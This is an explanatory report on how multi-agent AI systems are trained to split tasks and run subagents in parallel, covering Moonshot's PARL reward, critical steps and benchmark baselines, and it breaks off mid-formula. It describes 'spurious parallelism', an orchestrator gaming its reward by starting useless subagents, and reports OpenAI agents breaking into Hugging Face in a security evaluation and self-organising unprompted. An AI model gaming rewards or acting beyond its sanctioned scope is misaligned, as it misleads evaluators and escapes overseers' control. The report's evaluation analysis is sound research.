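# Evaluating how well trained AI agents divide tasks and carry them out in parallel

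## Agents, subagents and how their work is scored

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop, using tools and reading the results, until it judges a task finished. Several agents can work on one task at once, and some developers now train models to split a task into parts, start copies of themselves on the parts and combine the results, with no person directing them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained its model Kimi K2.5 to coordinate other agents and reported up to 100 of them working under it, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review of such systems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had together solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within a few days. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown explained that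 the company now trains some of its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for messaging each other. It is still an open question whether such teams can do things that one agent cannot, or only do the same things sooner.

### The loop, the harness and the context window

A language model by itself only produces text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, an overview of AI agents, describes the usual cycle. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, the standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a finished response or a tool call, such as a request to open a file or run a program. The harness executes any tool call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. An agent fixing a bug might repeat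 this cycle fifty times as it runs tests, reads errors and changes code.

Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly. The harness can change a score considerably. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.8 notes that results on OfficeQA, a set of questions about old US Treasury documents, are highly sensitive to the harness, for instance to whether the model receives extracted text or has to parse the original PDF files. A separate program, the evaluation harness, hands out the tasks, grades the results and keeps the run record, which is the full log of an agent's messages, tool calls and outputs.

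The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens. Every tool result adds to the prompt, so a long task fills the window, and an agent near the limit may contradict its early decisions or abandon work halfway. Many harnesses respond with compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary, at the risk of losing details that matter later. One practical reason to divide a task is that each new agent can start with a nearly empty window, so several agents can process more material than would fit in one window. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, each subagent had its own window of 200,000 tokens.

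Models are also priced by the token. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* listed Claude Opus 5's prices at release as $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Having ten agents each read the same background material costs ten times as much as having one read it, unless the harness lets them share it.

### Orchestrators and flat teams

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. The agents it starts are its subagents, and each does one part in its own context. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, defines starting a subagent as specifying four things: a description of its role, its model, its tools, and its local context or instructions. The orchestrator makes these choices during the run, so nobody knows beforehand how many subagents there will be or what they will do. Badly written instructions are harmful because a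 subagent may never see the original request.

Harnesses differ in how much the orchestrator can do while its subagents run. Anthropic tested two designs with Claude Opus 4.8. In one, the orchestrator's only tool is starting subagents, and it waits until all of them have returned. In the other, it keeps working with its own tools while up to four subagents run in parallel, and all of them can exchange messages.

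A flat team has no orchestrator. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each agent its own workspace and context, and a forum where any member could post or read notes at any time. They assigned no roles or work. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) studied teams that shared a log of findings and failures. Each agent also had to claim a numbered slot and declare an approach different from those already taken, which kept the team from converging too early. Some systems are only partly flat. In Anthropic's "fixed-agent team", the peers all see the whole task, but one of them coordinates and submits the answer.

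A flat team doesn't have to divide the task. Ten agents may all work on the whole problem and copy whichever idea works best. The team's score can then be evidence that sharing discoveries helps, but not evidence about whether splitting the task does.

### Reinforcement learning and verifiers

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. The model tries the same task several times, and a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how likely each next token is, to make the choices in well-rewarded attempts more likely and those in poorly rewarded attempts less likely. For example, if two of eight attempts pass and earn a reward of 1 while the other six earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each reward, so it reinforces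 each success with a strength of 0.75 and discourages each failure with a strength of 0.25. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from them.

A model can learn to do a task from rewards, without demonstrations. Starting a subagent is a tool call, and training can reinforce it like any other. If attempts that split the work get higher rewards, the model becomes more likely to split it. But the reward applies to the whole attempt, including steps that didn't help. If a model starts twenty subagents and succeeds because of one of them, training may make it more likely to start twenty again.

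Most of this training, and most testing, depends on a verifier, a program or test suite that automatically scores any proposed solution. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the others. Training requires scoring a very large number of attempts, and testing requires repeated trials because an agent's results vary between runs. Human graders are too slow and expensive for either. A second language model can grade solutions, but its scores vary and need to be calibrated against human scores. Anthropic cites a finding that the choice of judge model can shift scores on DRACO, a benchmark of research questions, by 10 to 25 points.

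A verifier scores only what it was written to check, so it can fail an agent that served the user well. Anthropic's guide describes an agent that found a loophole in an airline's booking policy, which gave the user a better result but failed the test as written. Relying on verifiers also skews the evidence towards programming, mathematics and optimisation, where automatic scoring is easy, and teams may behave differently on other tasks. Park and colleagues found that a team of two did no better than two independent attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. They attribute this to the feedback available during those tasks, which may not reliably separate better partial solutions from worse ones.

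### What can run in parallel

How much a team can save depends on the structure of the task. Take a small piece of software with five parts, and suppose one agent needs the number of minutes shown for each:

```
                  +--> B. import module (30) --+
                  |                            |
A. data format ---+--> C. calculations (40) ---+--> E. join and test
   (10)           |                            |    (20)
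                  +--> D. export module (20) --+
```

In this drawing, called a task graph, an arrow means that the later part needs the finished result of the earlier one. B, C and D are parallel because none of them needs another's result. A, C and E are sequential because each has to wait for the one before. A single agent takes 120 minutes. Three agents that do B, C and D at the same time finish in 10 + 40 + 20 = 70 minutes, the length of the longest chain. A fourth agent would not shorten this time unless C could be split. Moonshot AI used this idea in training Kimi K2.5, as a count of "critical steps".

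Seventy minutes is a best case because it leaves out the extra work of dividing the task. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) identifies two kinds of this work, both of which a single agent avoids. Subagents have to recover context the orchestrator already had, and outputs that do not fit together have to be reconciled. Such mismatches often arise because the graph left out shared decisions such as naming conventions. The paper's rule compares the total time for all the parts with the time for the longest part plus the time for both kinds of extra work. In the example, B, C and D take 90 minutes one after another and 40 side by side. If recovering the context took 20 minutes and reconciling the modules took 35, the parallel version would take 95 minutes, and one agent would be faster. Lin and colleagues report that existing parallel systems are often slower than a single agent for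 this reason.

A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives the general limit. Let *s* be the share of the work that cannot be divided and *N* the number of agents. If one agent needs one unit of time, the indivisible share still takes *s*, while the rest takes (1 − *s*)/*N*, so that

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

With *s* = 0.1, ten agents give a speed-up of about 5.3 and 100 agents about 9.2, and no number of agents can reach 10. The formula can overestimate the speed-up because it assumes that the divisible work splits evenly. In the example, *s* is 30/120, or 0.25, so by the formula three agents should double the speed and finish in 60 minutes. They need 70 because C is longer than B and D.

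Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested the limit on teams of one to five agents. Each team had twenty programming subtasks, with dependencies set so that about 90%, 50% or 20% of the work could run in parallel. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, speed-up was greater for more parallel tasks, as predicted, but it fell short of the limit even on the most parallel ones, at least for two of the three models. When the agents chose their own subtasks, the median team worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent. Agents overwrote each other's files and started on parts whose prerequisites did not exist yet. These small teams had no special training for such work, so the result is better evidence of how hard coordination is than of what a trained orchestrator can do.

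Amdahl's law concerns only the time needed to finish a fixed task. A team of agents could still reach a better answer than a single agent, and the share of the work that cannot be divided may be smaller on a larger task.

### Why a higher score is not enough

When evaluations compare a team of agents with a single agent, the team usually also uses more compute, runs in a different harness and gets more attempts. Each of these differences can raise a score by itself, so a higher score alone does not show that dividing the work helped.

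Token use is the most obvious difference. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents sharing a forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and found 266, while agents working independently found 21. But the coordinated group used 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents. The experimenters had also confined the independent agents to the core code, and about half of the group's finds were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

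The harness is harder to hold constant. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.5% as an orchestrator with subagents and 84.3% as a single agent. The orchestrator had an unlimited token budget, while the single agent was limited to 10 million tokens, and the two designs also managed their context windows differently. The 4.2-point difference could come from dividing the search, the larger token budget or the different context management.

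Extra attempts can produce large gains without teamwork. If one agent solves a task 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent agents solves it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If a verifier can pick out the successful attempt, the group's expected score is also 89%. This method is called best-of-N. Park and colleagues therefore compared their teams with the best of equally many independent agents. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, teams of five solved 8.0% of games and the best of five independent agents solved 2.2%. The teams used nearly twice the tokens, but matching their score took 33 independent agents and 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams used. This is good evidence that communication helped on these games, but weaker evidence that dividing the work helps, because the teams were flat and no agent split the task into parts.

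No such comparison exists for the most prominent result, the Navier–Stokes solution. Brown said he would give the use of many agents less than 10% of the credit, and attributed most of it to the strength of the underlying model. A team of 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000, but OpenAI has not run that experiment because of the expense.

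## How agents are trained to divide a task and work in parallel

Until recently, people decided in advance how a team of agents would divide its work. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of Claude Research, an Anthropic search product whose prompt fixed the subagents' roles and how many to start. Epoch AI predicted that developers would drop such rules and train models to make these choices themselves, because developers had enough compute for the necessary trial and error and an agent in the middle of a task knows more about it than whoever wrote the prompt.

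Among large developers, Moonshot AI has published the fullest account of training agents to divide a task and work in parallel. *Kimi K2.5*, its February 2026 technical report, describes Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). Academic groups have since published alternatives on a much smaller scale. OpenAI also trains models to work together, but almost everything known about its methods comes from interviews with one researcher.

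### Training only the orchestrator

PARL gives the orchestrator two extra tools. One creates a subagent with a name and standing instructions, and the other assigns it a task. The subagent then works with its own search, browsing and programming tools and returns a single message.

Training is difficult because a run may involve dozens of agents but ends in one reward. Suppose an orchestrator sends ten subagents to look up the revenues of ten companies. Nine return the right figure and the tenth misreads a table, so the final answer is wrong and the reward is 0. If training adjusted all eleven agents on that reward, it would discourage the nine correct searches along with the faulty one. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Training the orchestrator and subagents at the same time is also unstable, because an instruction that produced good work early on may produce something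 different after the subagents have changed.

Moonshot avoided both problems by updating only the orchestrator's weights and running the subagents from fixed checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved earlier in training. The orchestrator learns to make good use of a subagent's message, as it would a search result, but training does not improve the message itself. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares this to a football team in which only the coach learns, so wins and losses reflect the coach's decisions. To save compute, Moonshot started with small subagents and moved to larger ones later.

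Frozen subagents never learn to ask for missing information or to report in a more useful form, and their mistakes still lower the orchestrator's reward. The orchestrator may also learn to work around the weaknesses of these particular subagents. Moonshot has published no comparison with a version that trained both, so the case for freezing relies on argument. Freezing also leaves part of the credit problem unsolved, because the orchestrator makes many decisions in a run and they all share one reward.

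### The reward and the two failures it guards against

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r_PARL = r_perf + λ1 · r_parallel + λ2 · r_finish

Here r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel rewards starting subagents, and r_finish is the rate at which subagents complete their subtasks. The weights λ1 and λ2 set how much the two extra terms count, and Moonshot reduced both to zero over the course of training.

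The term r_parallel guards against serial collapse, in which the orchestrator never delegates and does everything itself. This can happen because a model that has only worked alone will probably delegate badly at first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it succeeds 50% of the time alone and 40% of the time when it delegates. Training only on r_perf would discourage delegation before the model could improve at it. If delegating earns an r_parallel of 1 and λ1 is 0.2, the average reward is 0.6 for delegating and 0.5 for working alone, so the model keeps practising delegation. If practice raises its success rate with subagents to 60%, delegation will still be the better choice once λ1 has fallen to zero.

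An orchestrator can easily collect a bonus for starting subagents by starting many of them without dividing the task sensibly, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The term r_finish reduces the incentive to do this because it gives no reward for subtasks that subagents can't complete. It is a weak safeguard by itself, since a subagent can easily complete a trivial subtask, and Moonshot has not published how it judges completion. Reducing both weights to zero removes the incentive.

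*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes r_parallel as a reward for speed-up over a serial run. Moonshot describes it as a reward for starting subagents, which is much easier to exploit. PARL accounts for speed separately, through a limit on critical steps.

### Critical steps

Moonshot divides a run into stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, usually for one step, and may start a group of subagents that run side by side. The group takes as long as its longest member, so

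critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the longest subagent).

For example, an orchestrator might use 2 steps, one to start three subagents and one to write the answer, while the subagents need 10, 12 and 40 steps. The run then has 64 steps in total but only 2 + 40 = 42 critical steps. The table shows what happens if the orchestrator divides the same work differently, assuming this creates no extra work.

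| How the subagents run | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 12 and 40 side by side | 64 | 42 |
| 10, 12, 20 and 20 side by side | 64 | 22 |
| 10, 6, 6 and 40 side by side | 64 | 42 |
| 10 and 12 side by side, then 40 | 65 | 55 |

Splitting the longest job nearly halves the count, but splitting the 12-step job doesn't reduce it. Delaying the longest job until the others have finished increases the count and adds an extra step for the orchestrator.

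Moonshot limited critical steps, rather than total steps, in both training and testing. Under a limit of 50, a single agent can do 50 steps of work. An orchestrator that uses 2 steps can start ten subagents that work in parallel for up to 48 steps each, or 480 in total. Dividing the work is therefore useful even after λ1 has reached zero.

The same property makes critical steps a poor measure of total computation. An extra subagent adds nothing to the count as long as it takes fewer steps than the longest one, even if its work is useless. The published PARL reward has no term for total computation, although Moonshot mentions a reward for using fewer tokens elsewhere in K2.5's training. Critical steps are also an imperfect measure of time, because one step may be a quick search and another a program that runs for ten minutes, and because subagents can all run at once only if there is enough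 hardware.

The training tasks also encouraged parallel work. Moonshot wrote tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, such as searching many independent sources, analysing long documents and downloading many files. The prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel. Accuracy and the degree of parallelism rose together during training, which *Kimi K2.5* presents as evidence that the orchestrator adapts its strategy, including whether to parallelise at all. But splitting the work almost always helps on tasks like these, so the curves cannot show whether the model also learned when not to split a task.

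The tested model also received some hints. The description of its tool for assigning tasks advises launching several agents at once "whenever possible". In Moonshot's showcase example, the orchestrator started 32 subagents to analyse 24 hours of gameplay in 32 video files. Its recorded reasoning mentions a file with instructions to use parallel subagents for large videos, so a person had already made the main decision.

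### K2.5's swarm against a single agent

Moonshot calls the orchestrator and its subagents a swarm, and compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three benchmarks. In one, WideSearch, an agent must collect many facts on a topic and is scored by item-level F1, which falls if the agent misses items or includes wrong ones. Moonshot built another, Swarm Bench, itself.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm | Difference (points) |
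|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 |
| BrowseComp, single agent clears its history when the window fills | 74.9 | 78.4 | 3.5 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 6.3 |
| Swarm Bench (in-house) | 41.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 |

The swarm's advantage on BrowseComp depends largely on how the single agent handles a full context window. In the first BrowseComp row, the single agent failed automatically whenever a task exceeded its window of 256,000 tokens. In the second, the harness deleted the history at that point and let the agent continue. This crude rule closed 14.3 points of the 17.8-point gap between the single agent and the swarm. The remaining 3.5 points are a fairer estimate of what the swarm added, though they come from a single run of the benchmark. Moonshot describes the swarm as a form of context management, since subagents pass on only what is relevant. It reports no single-agent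 score with cleared history for the other two benchmarks, where the same effect may account for part of the difference.

The Swarm Bench result is weak evidence about tasks in general, because Moonshot designed the benchmark to reward parallel work. Most of the benchmark also closely resembles the training tasks: open-ended web searches, batch downloads and reading more than 100 documents. The remaining category is writing texts of over 100,000 words.

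The swarm could also do far more work. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100, so ten subagents could make 1,000 tool calls. Moonshot has not published token totals for either system, but its product guide for the later K2.6 swarm warns that such tasks use several times as much credit as an ordinary agent task.

The evidence on speed is somewhat better, because Moonshot compared the time each system needed to reach the same score. On WideSearch the swarm was 3 times as fast as the single agent at a target F1 of 30% and 4.5 times as fast at 70%. As the target went up, the swarm's running time rose from about 0.6 to 1.6 units, although *Kimi K2.5* calls it near-constant, and the single agent's rose from 1.8 to over 7. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, gives the same 3 to 4.5-fold range as a reduction in critical steps and says this translates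 into a reduction in time of up to 4.5-fold, so it's unclear whether Moonshot timed the runs or inferred the times from the steps. The post also mentions an 80% cut in running time in internal tests, which would be a fivefold speed-up, but doesn't name the tasks.

The most important missing baseline for a claim about training is the model before PARL, used as the orchestrator with the same tools and subagents. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from learned orchestration and how much from having subagents. Moonshot also gives no results for a single agent with the swarm's token budget, for best-of-N, or for training without r_parallel or r_finish. It has not released the training data or the schedule on which λ1 and λ2 fell. The *Orchestration Traces* review concludes that the public material is enough to identify the method but not to reproduce it. Moonshot did release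 the trained model's weights and the swarm's prompt and tool definitions, so outsiders could run the equal-budget comparison with a single agent themselves, though not the comparison with the model before PARL.

In April 2026 Moonshot released K2.6 and raised the limits from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. These limits are what the product allows, not evidence that 300 subagents do better than 100, and Moonshot quotes the same 4.5-fold speed-up as before. It has described no new training method for K2.6, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* treats the larger numbers only as evidence of deployment scale. Moonshot also reports that the swarm raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 15.9% to 33.3%, which doesn't match the 60.6% and 78.4% in the technical report. It doesn't state the conditions behind the lower figures,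 so anyone citing Moonshot's BrowseComp gain needs to specify which pair of figures they are using.

### Comparing decisions from the same starting point

PARL does not determine which of the orchestrator's own decisions deserved the reward. This is especially hard to determine for the decision to start a subagent. A run with delegation may have succeeded and a run without it may have failed, but the two runs probably differed in many ways before the orchestrator made that choice. Isolating the effect of the decision requires trying both options from the same point in the same run.

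In *E³-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) train a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, as the orchestrator. Like Moonshot, they freeze the subagents. The orchestrator first proposes a milestone, an intermediate goal concrete enough to check. It then makes a task graph for that milestone and assigns each subtask to a subagent. The harness runs each subtask as soon as its prerequisites are complete, in parallel where possible, and the orchestrator uses the results to choose the next milestone.

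In training, the system first makes several complete attempts at a task. It then returns to randomly chosen decisions in those attempts, samples an alternative, and continues the run to the end. A branch at a milestone tries a different goal, while a branch at a plan keeps the goal but divides the work differently. This gives each decision a set of continuations to judge it by and alternatives with the same history to compare it with.

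Liu and colleagues reward each decision for performance, cost and completeness. The completeness reward is 1 if the milestone or plan is well formed and can actually run, and 0 otherwise. The cost reward compares what follows a decision with what follows its alternatives, so a cheaper choice than average earns a positive score. The performance reward is more unusual. If *k* of a decision's *n* continuations succeed, it is the estimated probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision that failed all *n* times:

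R_perf = 1 − B(*k* + 1, 2*n* − *k* + 2) / B(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1),

where B is the beta function. One success in one continuation gives 0.83 and four in four give 0.996, although the plain average is 1 in both cases. The formula thus gives more credit to a decision with more evidence behind it. It has an odd side effect, however: two successes in four give 0.92, more than one in one. The reward measures how strong the evidence is that a decision can work at all, as well as how often it works.

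The system scored highest on all seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, simulated household and shopping tasks, and research questions. It led the best competitor by 0.7 to 3.8 points. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and other tools, it scored 20.5% against 17.2%. When the researchers replaced the subagents with the stronger GPT-5-mini, without retraining the orchestrator, the scores rose to 45.7% and 43.1%. These comparisons are better controlled than Moonshot's, because all the systems used the same subagents and tools, and those with an orchestrator used the same model for it.

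In the ablations, training on independent attempts instead of branches lowered the average score by 3.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the type of task. Removing the cost reward lowered it by at most 1.7 points but increased token use by 24% to 82%. An orchestrator trained without this reward can therefore waste many tokens while its scores barely change, which is a reason to ask for token totals when judging a system like K2.5's.

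Between 16.7% and 40.4% of the calls to subagents ran in parallel, compared with none in the competing systems that Liu and colleagues examined. This can explain a shorter running time but not the higher scores, since independent subtasks should give the same results whether they run together or in turn. The higher scores must come from something else, such as better goals, better-chosen subtasks or a better match between subtasks and subagents. Runs were also short, at about 27 steps towards the end of training, compared with the 1,500 that Moonshot reports for K2.5. The published measure of efficiency counts only the tokens that subagents write, so it leaves out the orchestrator's planning.

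Even here, the orchestrator learns when to stop and answer only indirectly, through its milestones and plans. The *Orchestration Traces* review, which covered work up to May 2026, found no method that explicitly trained the decision to stop.

### Learning from subagents' requests

In both designs so far, a subagent can use only the instructions and tools it received at the start. If an orchestrator asks a subagent to arrange a meeting but doesn't give it access to the calendar, the subagent can only fail or run out of steps. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a subagent pause and ask for help. The subagent describes its progress, requests a change and gives evidence that the change is needed. The orchestrator can then revise the subtask, supply more tools, information or steps, or stop the subagent.

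The same messages help to train the orchestrator. After each one, a copy of the orchestrator's model judges whether an earlier decision by the orchestrator caused the problem. A vague instruction counts as a cause, but a user's change of mind halfway through does not. If so, the copy writes a short correction. The training algorithm adds this correction to the prompt for the original decision and measures how the orchestrator's choice changes. It then adjusts the orchestrator's weights to make the corrected choice more likely when the correction isn't in the prompt. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, except that here the model learns to imitate itself with the correction in its prompt.

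The full training loss is

L = L_outcome + λ · L_feedback,

where the first term reinforces the decisions in successful runs and the second teaches the corrections. A long run can therefore yield specific lessons about individual decisions, as well as one number at the end. The weak point is that the lessons depend on a model's judgement of its own mistakes.

Feng and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as the orchestrator and tested it on GAIA and on GAIA2, whose tasks change while the agent works on them. Unlike Moonshot, they report scores for the untrained model in the same harness.

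| Training of the orchestrator | GAIA (%) | GAIA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 29.7 |
| Imitation of expert runs | 72.4 | 43.8 |
| Imitation, then outcome reward only | 76.1 | 46.1 |
| Imitation, then outcome reward and subagent feedback | 77.9 | 49.2 |

The full training programme added 19.5 points on GAIA2, but 14.1 of them came from imitating expert runs, before the orchestrator had learned anything from its own runs. Subagent feedback added 3.1 points on GAIA2 and 1.8 on GAIA. It added 7.8 points on the GAIA2 tasks that test adaptability, but the scores in that category are consistent with only 32 tasks, which would make the gain two or three tasks.

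The ability to ask for changes helped even without this training. The system solved 55.5% of GAIA2 tasks with an off-the-shelf model, Gemini 3 Flash, as the orchestrator and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the subagents. A single DeepSeek agent solved 44.5%, and AOrchestra, a system that can change course only after a subagent has finished, solved 43.0%. The new system also cost 36% less per task than the single agent, partly because each subagent carried only the tools and context it needed. Feng and colleagues measured success and cost rather than the speed of parallel work, and in their formal description the orchestrator starts one subagent at a time. Their results therefore provide evidence about delegating well but little about working in parallel.

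### OpenAI's training among other agents

OpenAI appears to have gone further and trained models to work with peers as well as subordinates. The Decoder reported that Noam Brown was recruiting for a new multi-agent research team at OpenAI when the company's latest model was o1, its first reasoning model. In a June 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown compared existing AIs to cavemen, meaning that they lacked the cooperation that civilisation depends on. According to Understanding AI, Brown thought the field had relied on methods that needed too much guidance and would not scale, but he gave no examples.

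By September 2026 Brown could describe OpenAI's general approach, which is to give the models peers and messaging tools and encourage them to pursue objectives together. He called working together "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, so messages from other agents interrupted their reasoning, and they tended to carry on by themselves. This would make sense if their training had rewarded long, uninterrupted reasoning and had never rewarded using a message. Brown attributed the later success mainly to more general and more powerful models, and did not say what had changed in the training.

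Some evidence suggests that these habits carry over to situations nobody planned. Understanding AI reports that in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation, hundreds of them formed teams and divided up the work without being told to. But OpenAI has not published the reward, the training tasks, the number of agents that train together or a comparison with the same model before this training. It is also not known whether the agents share a single reward or whether they all learn at once, which Moonshot avoided by freezing its subagents.

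The *Orchestration Traces* review found the same gap in the public documents on two coding products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The documents explain how these products run agents in parallel, but not whether either company uses reinforcement learning to train the coordination. Outside testers can see how well the agents work together, but cannot yet attribute that performance to any particular part of their training.

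## Deciding what would count as a capability advance

A benchmark gain is a higher score on a particular test, whatever caused it. A capability advance is an improvement that carries over to new tasks and remains after an evaluator accounts for the budget, the harness and any leaked answers. The budget is the resources the system may use, measured in tokens, dollars, agent-hours or elapsed time. Developers mostly publish benchmark gains. A reader has to know what the developer is claiming before judging whether a gain reflects a capability advance.

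### Four claims behind one score

When a team of agents scores higher than a single agent, the developer could be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The team gets the same result sooner | The team reaches a fixed score in less elapsed time | One agent reaches that score just as soon |
| The team gets a better result for the same resources | The team scores higher when both sides spend the same total | One agent, or the best of several independent agents, does as well on that total |
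| The team gets a result that no single agent reaches at any practical budget | The team succeeds repeatedly, while single agents fail even with the largest budget anyone would pay for | A single agent succeeds within that budget |
| The gain carries over to tasks unlike those in training | The trained model beats its earlier version on new kinds of task | The gain disappears on those tasks |

A demonstration can easily mix these claims. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*, thousands of agents took 32 minutes to analyse data on millions of mouse brain cells, which the researchers thought would take people months to a year. Experts who didn't know which system wrote each report preferred the team's reports to a single agent's 75% of the time. The time comparison is with people, so it doesn't show that the team was faster than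 one agent. The experts' preference is evidence of a better result, but thousands of agents probably used far more tokens than one.

Park and colleagues provide better evidence of a gain for the same resources. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, once the share of games solved rose above 1%, groups of five independent agents needed 2.1 times as many tokens as communicating teams of five to reach the same score. Below about 400,000 tokens per agent, however, the independent agents scored higher because the teams had spent part of their budget on coordination. Whether there is a gain for the same resources can therefore depend on the budget.

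The same experiments come close to showing that a team can achieve something no single agent can. Single agents failed all 64 attempts at one game, LP85, while teams of five completed it in 13 of 20. But a single agent's true success rate could still be up to about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 23 independent agents would have a 65% chance of at least one success, which matches the team's success rate. Each agent also had the same allowance of actions per level, so a team had five times as many actions as a single agent. Giving a single agent as many actions as the whole team would be a stricter test. The result also applies only to the model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on these games.

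Another game, FT09, shows a different kind of gain. Single agents completed it in 9.4% of attempts and teams of three in 90%, so the teams were more reliable at something single agents could already do occasionally.

Current models keep improving for so long that nobody can test every practical budget. In No Priors' podcast interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Noam Brown said that recent models in a good harness can work for weeks before their scores level off, and that the UK AI Security Institute had found models still improving at 100 million tokens. An evaluator who claims that single agents cannot do something should therefore report the largest budget they tried.

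There is less evidence that a trained orchestrator's gains carry over to new tasks. Swarm Bench, Moonshot AI's own test of Kimi K2.5, closely resembles the model's training tasks. Park and colleagues gave their agents a communication protocol but did not train them in teamwork, so their results cannot show whether such training carries over.

### Possible sources of a fifteen-point rise

Suppose a developer's old release scored 60% on a benchmark and its new release, which can start subagents, scores 75%. The possible explanations for this increase also apply to most real announcements.

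| Possible source | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| A stronger underlying model | Old and new models as single agents, with the same harness and budget |
| Training in delegation | The same model before and after that training, with the same subagents and tools |
| The harness | The same model in the old and new harnesses |
| A larger budget | The same system at the old and new budgets |
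| More attempts | Both releases with the same number of attempts and the same way of choosing among them |
| Leaked answers | Both releases on equally hard tasks that nobody has published |
| Chance | Repeated runs of both releases, with a confidence interval for the difference |

Extra attempts alone could explain the whole rise. If the old release has a 60% chance of solving each task, best-of-N with two attempts would raise its score to 84%. Brown warned on the podcast that a best-of-five score can make a system look better than it is.

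The number of tasks affects how much of the difference between the releases' scores could be due to chance. With 100 tasks and one run of each release, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 2 to 28 points, so the new release is probably better, though perhaps only slightly. With 40 tasks, the interval is about −5 to 35 points, and the releases could be equally good. These intervals treat the two runs as independent samples. Comparing the releases task by task usually narrows the intervals.

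A difference in budget can also hide an improvement. Brown said that GPT-5.5 initially looked only a few points better than GPT-5.4 on some benchmarks because the older model thought for much longer at its highest setting. With equal thinking time, the newer model was well ahead. Brown recommends fixing a budget in advance or plotting the score against the compute used.

The gains from the sources in the table may not add up to 15 points. A new harness might not help the old model but greatly help a model trained to use it, so experiments that isolate the effect of training have to test combinations of changes as well as single changes.

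### Whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named for

Even if delegation training caused the whole rise, the benchmark might not measure delegation in general. Psychologists have long had a similar problem with personality, which they cannot measure directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure.

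*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers conferences up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it cannot show whether newer tests of orchestrators are better.

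One requirement is that the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, which Bean and colleagues call content validity. Their example is AIME, a mathematics exam that people take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers. A delegation benchmark has the same weakness if all its tasks split neatly into parts, because it never tests whether an orchestrator can leave a task whole.

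A benchmark should also measure as little as possible besides the skill it is meant to test. BrowseComp did not meet this requirement as a test of K2.5's delegation, because the single agent closed most of its gap with the swarm when it was allowed to clear its history. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring unrelated skills separately.

Evaluators can also examine how scores on different benchmarks relate to each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two criteria from measurement theory. Under convergent validity, benchmarks for the same ability should rank models similarly. Under discriminant validity, they should agree with each other more than with benchmarks for other abilities. A latent factor model expresses both criteria by treating scores as the product of a few hidden abilities. A simple version for delegation would be

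score = *a* + *b* · *G* + *c* · *D* + error,

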